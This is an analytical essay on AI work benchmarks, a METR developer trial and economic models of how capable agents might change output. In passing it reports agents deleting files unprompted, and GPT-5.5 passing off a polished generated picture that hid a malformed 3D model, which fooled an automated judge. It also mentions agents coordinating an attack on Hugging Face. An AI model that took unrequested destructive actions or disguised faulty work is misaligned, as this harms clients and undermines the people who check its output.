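*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations, chosen for having the largest total wages within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. Professionals from these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks like those in their own jobs, and the tasks take an expert seven hours on average. In one, described by Brand and Burnham (2026) in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote from a price list. In blind comparisons of AI and human work on 220 of the tasks, other experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so taste evidently played a part as well as correctness.

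The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index mostly from past projects bought from freelancers (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They paid an average of $41 per project, which included the brief and the files needed to do the work. They kept 240 of 550 projects. Three people judge each AI result, and the majority decides. The team had tried detailed checklists, but work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so the judges now rate each project as a whole.

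Mercor, which runs a marketplace for professional experts, staged client projects to build the *APEX-Agents* test (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026). Bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out 33 projects for five to ten days each, taking roles such as partner and analyst and producing emails, chats and spreadsheets. The experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could do only by searching these files, which average 166 per project. An AI judge checks each answer against about four criteria, and the agent must meet all of them. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with human graders on 98.5% of the criteria in a sample. It also ranked first on the test, but the sample showed no sign that it favoured its own work. The experts tested draft tasks on leading models and made them harder, so the scores are better for tracking progress than for estimating how much of a banker's work AI can do.

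AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks across four simulated projects in fields such as product management and corporate strategy. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), experts from companies including Google and McKinsey spent months developing the tasks. The score combines yes-or-no checks with comparisons between two models' work, on both analysis and presentation. The grading appears to be automatic, since Artificial Analysis publishes the prompts for it.

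The table gives each test's best score at launch and its best later score. The February figures come from Brand and Burnham, and the 15.8% comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Test | Average human time | Judge | Best score at launch | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Experts, comparing unlabelled work | 47.6% (September 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
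| Remote Labor Index | 28.9 hours | Three people, by majority | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (mid-2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 1.8 hours (estimate) | An AI model with a checklist | 24% (January 2026) | 30% (February 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | Not stated | Apparently AI models | 3% (June 2026) | Relative ratings only |

Claude Fable 5 completed 38 of the 240 projects, or 15.8%, which replaces the 16.1% first published. The record at launch was six projects, or 2.5%, set by an agent called Manus. Those six were low-paying, so Manus would have earned only 1.2% of the total pay.

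The table has no later percentage for AA-Briefcase because its leaderboard ranks models by Elo, a rating that depends partly on how a model's work compares with other models' work. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 1811 points and Fable 5.2 third with 1781. Fable 5, the leader in June, was no longer in the top 15. The newer models are clearly better, but an Elo rating can't show whether they now complete 5% of the tasks or 30%.

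### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagreed

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval have more similar standards than it seems. Having a client accept a whole project, as the Remote Labor Index requires, sounds much harder than matching an expert on one specified deliverable, as GDPval requires, but judges on both compare the AI's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success. A usable report that loses on GDPval because the expert's was slightly better would probably pass on the Remote Labor Index.

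The freelance projects did not leave the agent more to find out than the other test did. Brand and Burnham point out that both tests supply all the relevant information and little else.

A whole project gives an agent more chances to fail. If a project requires five documents and a model gets each one right 47.6% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right 2.4% of the time. That almost exactly matches the best score on the Remote Labor Index at launch, but probably by coincidence. By February 2026 the best GDPval score was 74%, from which the same calculation would predict 22% on the Remote Labor Index, but the actual record was about 4%.

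Project length doesn't explain much either. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, newer models did no worse on the long ones, and perhaps slightly better. At launch, the agents passed too few projects to check for this pattern. The models still can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. This result also limits how far time horizons, which assume that longer tasks are harder, can apply outside programming and similar work.

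The biggest difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is probably the medium. GDPval is mostly research and writing delivered as office documents, while the Remote Labor Index is largely video, 3D models, drawings and sound. Mazeika and colleagues found that 46% of the AI deliverables on the index were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete; some were both. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Agents often could not check work that they had to look at or operate, such as a building design or a game. Yet even when the index launched, they did well on its report-writing projects, which are the most like GDPval's tasks.

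The harness lowered agents' first scores on the Remote Labor Index, but it was not the main reason the scores were low. According to Brand and Burnham, agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. After the team extended the time and installed more programs, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%.

The gap between the two tests has widened since launch in percentage points but shrunk as a ratio. It was 45 points at launch, 70 by February 2026, and at least 58 after Fable 5's result, since the GDPval record can't have fallen below 74%. The best GDPval score was 19 times the best Remote Labor Index score at launch. After Fable 5's result, it could be at most 6.3 times as high, even if a model had scored 100% on GDPval.

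Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index is weak evidence of a discontinuity. The record rose from 2.5% to 4.2% in about three and a half months, and Fable 5 raised it to 15.8% about four months later. By AI Impacts' formula, that put Fable 5 roughly 20 months ahead of a linear trend, or five months ahead of an exponential one. Neither figure is robust, because the earlier trend consists only of a rise from six successful projects to ten, and the testers improved the harness again before they ran Fable 5.

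### A rejected ring and an accepted web page

In one project that Fable 5 failed, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with the rectangular emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, which is a pointed oval. The client also asked for an updated 3D model and realistic images of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold. Fable 5 produced the model and images with the new stone, and the Center for AI Safety considered the result much better than earlier systems' attempts. But the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, had a crude rounded shape that no professional would deliver.

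Fable 5 stayed on track to the end of the project, but it failed on a detail that a jeweller would notice and that the agent either missed or accepted. More persistence would have helped only if the agent had also detected the fault. The ring is therefore an example of missing judgement, and it supports the critics who doubt that AI lacks only agency in the narrow sense.

One accepted project from 2025 was an interactive data visualisation for the web, made by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It required only code, so the agent did not have to shape a surface in a design program or judge the quality of a drawing. This seems to be why the project was accepted, as Mazeika and colleagues describe simple visualisations of this kind as well within the agents' abilities. They add that such projects make up only a small part of remote work.

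### METR's trials with programmers

The four benchmarks test AI on its own, but METR tested how much it helps people. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers worked on open-source software, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

One possible reason is that these developers already knew their projects well, as did the METR staff who were much faster than outside contractors on their own code. An agent that could save a contractor a day might save a maintainer less time than it takes to explain the task and check the result.

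The 19% figure applies only to the models of early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports later data suggesting that newer models speed developers up, but METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable because developers' choices make AI look less useful than it is. Some developers declined to take part because they expected AI to speed up their work and did not want to work without it. Others took part but held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

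A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. A developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If she keeps four of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 8%.

Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. Suppose a developer gives three four-hour tasks to three agents and finishes all of them after five hours. Each task took 25% longer than it would have by hand, yet the developer did 12 hours' work in five. The trial was designed for people who work on one task at a time. As agents become better at working alone, fewer developers work that way, so the trial's results become less reliable. METR is exploring other methods, including automated analysis of the records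 that coding agents leave.

### The same model with and without help

If a model does much better in a new harness, part of what it lacked was outside the model. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, whose work often had obvious formatting faults. They wrote a general prompt telling it to check its work carefully and look at its pages as images before handing them in. GPT-5 then inspected its work this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. But experts' preference for its work rose by only 5 percentage points, so the prompt made up for only a small part of what the model lacked.

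Results from AA-Briefcase also suggest that models present their work better when they inspect the files they make. The two models with the best presentation scores inspected their files 21 and 12 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hardly ever did. This is only a correlation, and the higher-scoring models may also be better designers.

At the launch of the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it operated a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. The difference is only two projects, so the comparison is very weak evidence about how the choice of harness affects performance.

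For the 2026 update, the testers gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a larger budget. They also added a critic, a second agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results but did not publish by how much, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models and how much from better harnesses. Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%, is better evidence about the model because both ran in the same harness. However, Fable 5 had three times the budget, though its tokens also cost more.

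APEX-Agents gives some idea of how much a human reviewer could add. Vidgen and colleagues ran every model eight times on each task. Gemini 3 Flash passed 24% of the tasks on an average attempt and 36.7% at least once in eight. A reviewer who always recognised a correct answer could have raised its score by about half by choosing among its attempts. If each attempt had had an independent 24% chance of success, the model would have solved 89% of the tasks at least once. Instead, it failed 63% of them all eight times, so more retries would probably have made little difference. A reviewer who explained the model's mistakes might have helped more, but the study didn't test that.

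The reviewer also has to be good at spotting faults, and AI reviewers often are not. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that could open a project's files in the right programs and decide whether a client would accept the work. On work by the earlier models used to calibrate it, the judge's average pass rate matched that of human reviewers. But it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. Even if the judge accepted every good project, about two thirds of the projects it accepted were bad. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, so anyone who looked only at the picture would have missed that its 3D model of the room was malformed.

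There is less evidence on how people perform when working with AI. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated from GDPval results that an expert could save time and money by trying a model first, reviewing the result and doing the job by hand if necessary. The estimate did not come from a trial of experts working that way. Much may also depend on the user. One Useful Thing describes a study of people using Claude Code in which software engineers had about the same success rate as people in other professions, and how well users knew the subject they were working on mattered more. A benchmark that gives the agent no supervisor can underestimate its usefulness to an expert, while a trial with experts can overestimate its usefulness to everyone else.

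### Months, colleagues and responsibility

All four benchmarks give the agent one set of instructions and grade what it hands in. The agent can't ask the client a question, show a draft or learn from a complaint. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require contact with the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. GDPval leaves out work that requires communication between people or depends on unwritten knowledge. Models performed worse on the same GDPval tasks when they were given less background.

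AA-Briefcase comes closer to testing whether an agent can find out what a job requires. The strongest group of models passed about 55% of checks that depended only on the instructions, but about 40% of those that required information from five or more files. That drop is one of the more direct measurements of a part of agency, although checks that need more files may also be harder in other ways. Artificial Analysis organises the tasks into weeks, but a model starts each task without its own earlier work. If its sales forecast in week one is wrong, it doesn't have to build on that forecast in week three or explain the error. Vending-Bench does make an agent deal with the consequences of its decisions over a simulated year, but only in a single small business.

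Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, which is closer to an ordinary job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the models to the standard staff expect of human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the available marks. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. These are still separate tasks, and an employee also has to decide which to do first.

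Separate tasks make up only part of most jobs. The 227 analysts, consultants and lawyers Mercor surveyed spent 47% of their time on the core activities of their profession. They spent the rest on communication, meetings, administration, learning and unproductive time. An agent might need fewer meetings than a person, but a perfect score on APEX-Agents would not show whether it could do the other work, or whether colleagues would have to do more of it on the agent's behalf.

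The benchmarks also don't test responsibility, because a failed task harms nobody. On APEX-Agents, an empty answer and a confident but wrong legal opinion both score zero, though a client might lose far more by relying on the wrong opinion. In 36 of 30,720 attempts, agents deleted files that nobody had asked them to delete. The checklists cover only the work requested, so an agent could delete a client's records and still pass.

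## Why capable agents may or may not change economic output

Suppose a consultancy spends half of its working hours writing reports and the other half in meetings with clients. An agent that wrote the reports instantly and for free would let the same staff serve twice as many clients, but no more than that, because each client would still need as many meetings as before. If a share s of the work stops taking any time and the rest doesn't change, output per worker can rise to at most

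1 ÷ (1 − s)

times its old level, which is twofold at 50% and tenfold at 90%. The meetings are a weak link, a step in production that limits total output however well the other steps are done. Because of weak links, an agent could do excellent work on every benchmark and still have little effect on the economy.

The formula assumes that the people who used to write reports can run meetings instead. If they can't, the firm saves their wages but serves no more clients. It also assumes that the firm keeps working the same way. If clients asked the agent their questions directly, most meetings would disappear and the limit would rise. Economists tend to forecast much slower growth from AI than the people building it do. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes this largely to economists' belief that weak links are a serious constraint.

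### Weak links and O-rings

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of the American economy around weak links. In a simple version, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Yᵢ:

Y = (∑ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential. Even if every task but one had infinite output, total output would only equal the output of that one task.

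The effect on total output depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose a task earns a share s of all income and its output becomes infinite, while the output of the other tasks stays the same. Total output then rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1)). If σ is 0.5, this factor is 1 ÷ (1 − s), so unlimited free software would make an economy that spends 2% of its income on software only about 2% richer. If σ is 0.8, it would be about 8% richer. For a group of tasks that earns half of all income, the same two values of σ give a twofold and a 16-fold rise. Economists who agree about what AI can do may therefore disagree widely about its effect on output if they assume different values of σ.

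Making a single input abundant can have a weak effect on output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that today's desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a related model in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a passage in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), the economist David Autor explains the model's main consequence, which is that if one failed step ruins the whole product, making some steps more reliable makes the remaining human steps more valuable.

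Suppose a job has five steps and each goes right 90% of the time. The whole job succeeds 59% of the time. A person who halves her errors on one step raises that by about 3 percentage points, because many of the jobs that no longer fail at her step fail at another. If AI does the other four steps perfectly, the same improvement raises the success rate by 5 points, so an employer should pay more for the same skill.

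Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have applied the O-ring model to AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes automation in their model as lumpy because workers reallocate their time. Suppose a clerk divides her day between two tasks and gets each right 90% of the time. If a machine takes over one, she can spend all day on the other and get it right 95% of the time. To replace her on that task without a loss of quality, the machine must now reach 95%, when 90% would have been enough before. Until it does, the firm pays her full wage, so it saves on wages only when the last task is automated.

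The order of tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* accounts for the time it takes to hand work between people and machines. Suppose a job has six steps of 20 minutes each, and every hand-off takes 10 minutes. An AI that can do only steps one, three and five saves an hour of work but requires five hand-offs, so the net saving is 10 minutes. If it learns step two, the saving rises to 50 minutes, and if it then learns step four, to 90. A modest gain in ability can therefore multiply the benefit when it lets the AI take over a step between two it already does. This is one way agency could matter more than skill at any single step.

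### Slow change followed by a surge

Suppose AI takes over another 10% of the original work every year, and that workers can always move to whatever remains. The limit on output per worker rises slowly at first:

| Year | Share of work automated | Limit on output per worker | Growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 times | 11% |
| 3 | 30% | 1.4 times | 14% |
| 5 | 50% | 2 times | 20% |
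| 7 | 70% | 3.3 times | 33% |
| 8 | 80% | 5 times | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 10 times | 100% |

In year ten, AI takes over the last tenth of tasks and the limit disappears. AI automates tasks at the same pace throughout, but output grows nine times as fast in year nine as in year one. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds the same pattern in a fuller model, where growth comes later when tasks depend more strongly on one another.

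Jones and Tonetti also find slow change at first in their simulations. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs. Firms gain from automation mainly because it moves tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. The model implies that if American businesses had stopped extending machines to new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their later growth in total factor productivity (the output they get from given amounts of labour and capital).

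In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. Growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links, the tasks that hold back total output. Jones and Tonetti call the results speculative. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step they describe as heroic.

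Growth in the faster scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), but the blogger expects at least 30% because they think automation will come earlier. The disagreement is mostly about the hardest tasks. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation*, the change stays slow only if some tasks are easy enough to automate early while others take many orders of magnitude more resources. If the hardest tenth of the work needs only slightly better agents than the rest, growth surges soon after the first gains.

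The surge also doesn't require AI to do everything. Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In his model, the economy automates all bottleneck work as computing power expands, and output then grows with computing power even if people still do some supplementary work. People may always prefer human ballerinas, for example, but a shortage of them wouldn't stop AI from building more factories.

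So far, the economy resembles the early rows of the table. In an interview with Patel, Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, said that in a sense nothing has been completely automated yet, because people still do some of the work further up every supply chain. Patel said in the same interview that wages make up about 60% of the economy, roughly the same share as for centuries. One would expect a stable share if machines and people complement each other, though Trammell's fellow guest Alex Imas mentioned a suspicion that the share looks stable partly because of accounting errors.

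### Why a single agent may be the wrong unit

Weak links limit what any one worker, human or AI, can achieve, but companies combine workers to get round their weaknesses. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) therefore ask what happens when organisations of people and AI agents compete. Imas called the solo AI agent "the wrong economic object" in a note about the essay. Imas, Koh and Legg all work at Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded and which sells AI.

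The technical paper *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes competence from coordination. Competence, or skill at tasks such as coding, raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination, or skill at working with others, determines how large a firm can become before its members get in one another's way.

In one example, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which gives more weight to its weaker skill. Each specialist alone has a competence of 1.8. A coder and a writer together average 5 on both skills, so their competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 on both skills would be more competent than either specialist alone but less competent than a coder and a writer together.

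Real people seem to complement one another in this way. Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) reports that Imas and colleagues assessed 100 people in six fields and found that complementary pairs performed 32% better than random ones. Copies of one model can't combine their strengths because they tend to fail on the same tasks.

Coordination works differently. In the example, the size at which a firm produces most per worker is:

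best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

The table below applies their formulas to firms with a competence of 1.

| Coordination score | Best size of firm | Output per worker at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (their specialists) | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1 | No limit | Approaches 5.8 |

Above a score of 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one, so in a large enough market, a single giant firm of AI agents can undercut everyone else. But firm size jumps much more than productivity does. At a score of 1.01, a firm with a million agents would produce only 6.6 per agent. A forecaster who saw one firm take over an industry could therefore greatly overestimate the growth in the industry's output.

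Today's agents appear to be below that threshold. Imas and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, partly because they lost information when they passed work on. Infobae reports that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on an open mathematics problem for 88 hours, and that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown would not attribute even 10% of the achievement to the number of agents. Agents coordinated more effectively in July 2026, when about 700 of them divided up the tasks in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Infobae attributes this to the immediate signal of success or failure from each attempt, which most business decisions don't provide.

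Imas and colleagues expect wages to change before employment or market structure. In their example, an AI about as capable as the average person cuts specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, while all 14 people keep their jobs. Firms can copy the AI for the price of computing power, which pushes down the price of what people produce. A steady employment rate would therefore be poor evidence that AI was having no effect.

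Employment can later fall either gradually or suddenly. In one version of the example, people and AI work in the same firm, and the firm smoothly reduces its specialists from 4.58 to zero as the AI becomes more competent (the model allows fractions of a worker). When people and AI work in separate firms and AI coordination improves, AI-only firms become cheaper at a coordination score of about 0.85, and the number of employed specialists falls from twelve to zero at once. Because that score is well below 1, a sudden loss of jobs doesn't require agents that coordinate better than any human organisation.

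All these numbers come from an invented economy with convenient formulas, and Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing what current tests leave out. Most benchmarks measure one agent at a time, so they might miss a large improvement in coordination.

### Whether diffusion sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's economic effects will take decades, because people, organisations and institutions change slowly. On this view, a discontinuous jump in capability would not cause one in output, because firms would still have to find uses for the new model, connect it to their systems, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for its mistakes.

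According to Mint, factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around electric power. Productivity growth was also disappointing for years after personal computers became common. Much of the revival in American productivity growth in the 1990s came from retailers, which used computers to reorganise deliveries and stock.

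Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory, an agent might do much of the reorganising itself by reading the company's documents, learning its procedures and asking colleagues what it doesn't understand. This is the reasoning behind Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker. *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* adds that AI systems could share what they learn by copying it instead of teaching one another. A commenter there doubts that copying will remain so simple once systems learn continuously, since each copy would then have learned different things.

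New firms can also avoid the delay of reorganising, because they have no old procedures to replace. Imas and colleagues allow for the possibility that AI agents form their own firms. If such a firm can undercut an established competitor, it doesn't matter how slowly the competitor reorganises.

Neither route removes every delay. Suppose a firm needs three years to benefit fully from agents: two to connect software and retrain staff, and one to wait for regulators, customers and existing contracts. An agent that handles its own integration might eliminate most of the first two years but would have little effect on the third. Diffusion would then take about a year, which is slower than the release of new models but much faster than electrification.

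Current agents don't integrate themselves well into organizations. One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap* reports that executives at many companies describe teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times as productive with AI, without any productivity boom across the company. The teams are held up by the legal, marketing and sales departments, and they cause political fights. These figures are anecdotal, but they are what one would expect from a weak link, since a team that finishes a product in a week may still wait two months for legal approval.

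The newsletter also describes using Claude Tag, which lets everyone in a team's chat give Claude assignments. Claude took assignments from everyone and produced a lot of material, but neither it nor its colleagues knew what its role was. A new employee would usually have settled that in the first week. The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor therefore holds for an agent with enough agency, but not for the agents firms have now.

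### Tools, agents and the cost of checking

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, estimates how much agents might add to growth if nothing delayed them. It simulates two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI can replace them, and firms can make more agents by buying more computing power.

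On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and its economy is about 3.6 times as large by 2045. A few extreme simulations pull these averages up, and the median difference in growth is 2.6 points. If Tool World grew by 2% a year, a steady lead of 2.6 points would make Agent World about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. In roughly 2% of simulations, Tool World grows faster, because Agent World's agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

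Most of the gap follows from how Sytsma defines the two worlds. The size of the human population limits research in Tool World but not in Agent World, so we should expect Agent World to grow faster in most cases. Sytsma also ignores transition costs and assumes that developers have already made agents safe. The scenarios show what might be at stake in building agents, but they are not evidence against slow diffusion because they leave it out.

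One of Sytsma's results supports the idea of a late surge. In simulations where agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, Agent World's growth is 25 or more percentage points higher by 2045. Partial replacement brings much smaller gains because, as in the consultancy, the work still done by humans limits the value of the rest.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) think that this last contribution will be checking. They expect the cost of any measurable work to fall towards zero, and growth to be limited by how much of it people can verify. Suppose a person takes nine hours to write a legal document and a colleague takes one hour to check it. An agent that writes a thousand drafts an hour can raise output at most tenfold, because each draft still takes an hour to check. Halving the checking time would then double output, but making the agent faster would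 add nothing.

Firms can avoid this limit by not checking the agents' work. MIT Sloan (2026), where Catalini works, warns of a "hollow economy", where firms deploy agents that score well on visible measures such as speed and volume while their errors accumulate. Each firm keeps the savings, but others bear part of the risk. More reports, more code or even higher sales may therefore not indicate that agents are producing more of value, at least until the errors come to light.

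AI could also do some of the checking, which would raise the limit. But a reviewer can't replace human verification if it accepts as much bad work as the automated judge on the Remote Labor Index did. Better judgement may therefore raise output more than the ability to work for longer, because it would reduce errors and make them easier to find.

### What firms and national statistics show

In February 2026, Mint cited two surveys of American workers. In one, the share who used generative AI in their jobs rose from 31% to 41% over the year to November 2025, and in the other it rose from about 30% to 36%. Only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. Generative AI was involved in 5.7% of all working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024.

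Studies in real workplaces found average productivity gains of 15% to 30%. If AI spreads to another 1.6% of working hours with the same gains, total productivity rises by roughly 0.24% to 0.48%. Mint calculates 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points over the year but argues that this is too high, since workers don't always use the time they save productively and some AI output needs correcting.

A gain of that size is hard to find in national statistics. American productivity grew by an estimated 1.9% in 2025, slightly below its long-run average of about 2%. Without AI, it might have grown by only 1.5%, or by the same amount. Output outgrew employment by at least two percentage points in 2025, but it has done so in about a third of the years since 1950, so that gap isn't a sign of AI either.

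Building AI also raises output before anyone uses it. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for some 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025, though his calculation didn't subtract imported equipment such as chips. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found underlying productivity gains close to zero after excluding the effect of such investment. A forecaster who used this growth to judge how useful AI was would mostly be measuring spending on building it.

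All of this data predates the agents of 2026, and much of it predates the coding agents that impressed programmers in December 2025. It is good evidence that chatbots had not transformed the economy by the end of 2025, but it can't show what better agents have done since. Better data may also be slow to arrive. Imas told Patel that economists don't track which jobs AI creates or destroys and don't know how much more of a product people would buy if AI made it cheaper.

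Infobae reports on a November 2026 survey by Anthropic of 58 of its US business customers. Only two had eliminated any of their own positions because of AI, but two thirds had slowed hiring, and nine had cut back on outside suppliers of well-defined tasks. These firms chose to buy AI and answered a survey from the company that sells it, so they probably use it more than most firms do.

Infobae also reports on studies that Google DeepMind collected about the occupations most exposed to AI. Young people's employment in these occupations fell by between 7.7% and 19%, and starting wages fell by 4.2%, while experienced workers kept their jobs and pay. The studies don't prove that AI caused these declines. The results also only partly fit Imas and colleagues' prediction, because employment fell as well as wages, and by a larger percentage. Employers may find it easier to hire fewer people than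 to offer lower pay, and their model leaves out that difference.

AI companies' revenue is better evidence of demand, because customers are unlikely to keep paying for something they consider useless. Robin Hanson claims in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a November 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, that this revenue has levelled off, but he gives no figures. His claim is hard to reconcile with Todd's estimate that the leading companies' combined revenue was growing eightfold a year in early 2026.

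Revenue can grow fast while the effect on output stays small. The best figure for March 2026 put revenue at an annual rate of $60 billion, or about 0.2% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy. If all customers were American and gained five times what they paid, the benefit would be about 1% of output. Revenue would need to grow several times over before national statistics could show much difference.

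### What happened in software

Software is the best place to compare these views, because agents came into use there first. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. This gap is what we would expect if weak links limit output, because before a company can release a program, people have to decide what it should do, review the code, test it with users and fix the problems they find.

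Adapting the 1 ÷ (1 − s) formula shows how large the other steps would have to be. If programmers wrote code 2.8 times as fast and releases rose by 30%, coding must have been about 36% of the work of a release, and the other steps about 64%. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56%. This calculation is rough because it uses the highest figure for coding activity, a 180% increase, and more activity doesn't always mean that programmers finish the same work sooner.

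If diffusion sets the pace, there should also be a temporary gap between coding and releases, because individual programmers would change their habits before large companies did. Something like this is happening at Microsoft. Infobae reports that in November 2026 the company offered voluntary departures to 60,000 employees, a quarter of its staff, and wants those who stay to direct agents. That was almost a year after many programmers had begun to hand over most of their coding. The delay is long by the standards of AI, but much shorter than the decades it took to redesign factories around electricity.

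Catalini's argument also explains why more code might not lead to many more releases. Programmers can test code by running it, but if people must still read it before they trust it, the speed of review limits how much they can release.

The evidence supports the drop-in worker view less well. If agents could already replace programmers without any reorganisation, software companies should have replaced many of them by now. Of these examples, the Argentine software industry comes closest to that. According to Infobae, its exports rose by 17% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, to $1.56 billion, while it lost 549 registered jobs. The industry's managers give several causes, and report that clients now want more senior teams that can solve business problems as well as write code. That fits the O-ring model, in which automating one step raises the value of skill at the others.

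Another objection, from Hanson, is that programmers' total wages have not noticeably risen, which he says economists would expect if AI had made programmers much more productive. But whether total wages rise depends on how much more software customers buy as its price falls. If programmers become twice as productive and the price of each feature halves, total spending on programmers rises by 50% when customers want three times as many features, and falls by 25% when they want only one and a half times as many. Flat total wages are therefore compatible with a large rise in productivity, although they do suggest that demand for software hasn't surged.

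The evidence from software best fits the weak-links explanation, though slow diffusion may be why the links are still weak. More time would help distinguish the two explanations. If companies reorganise and software releases catch up with coding output while the models stay the same, slow diffusion was the main obstacle. If releases stay far behind until agents can also choose what to build and judge whether it is good, the obstacle was work that agents could not yet do.
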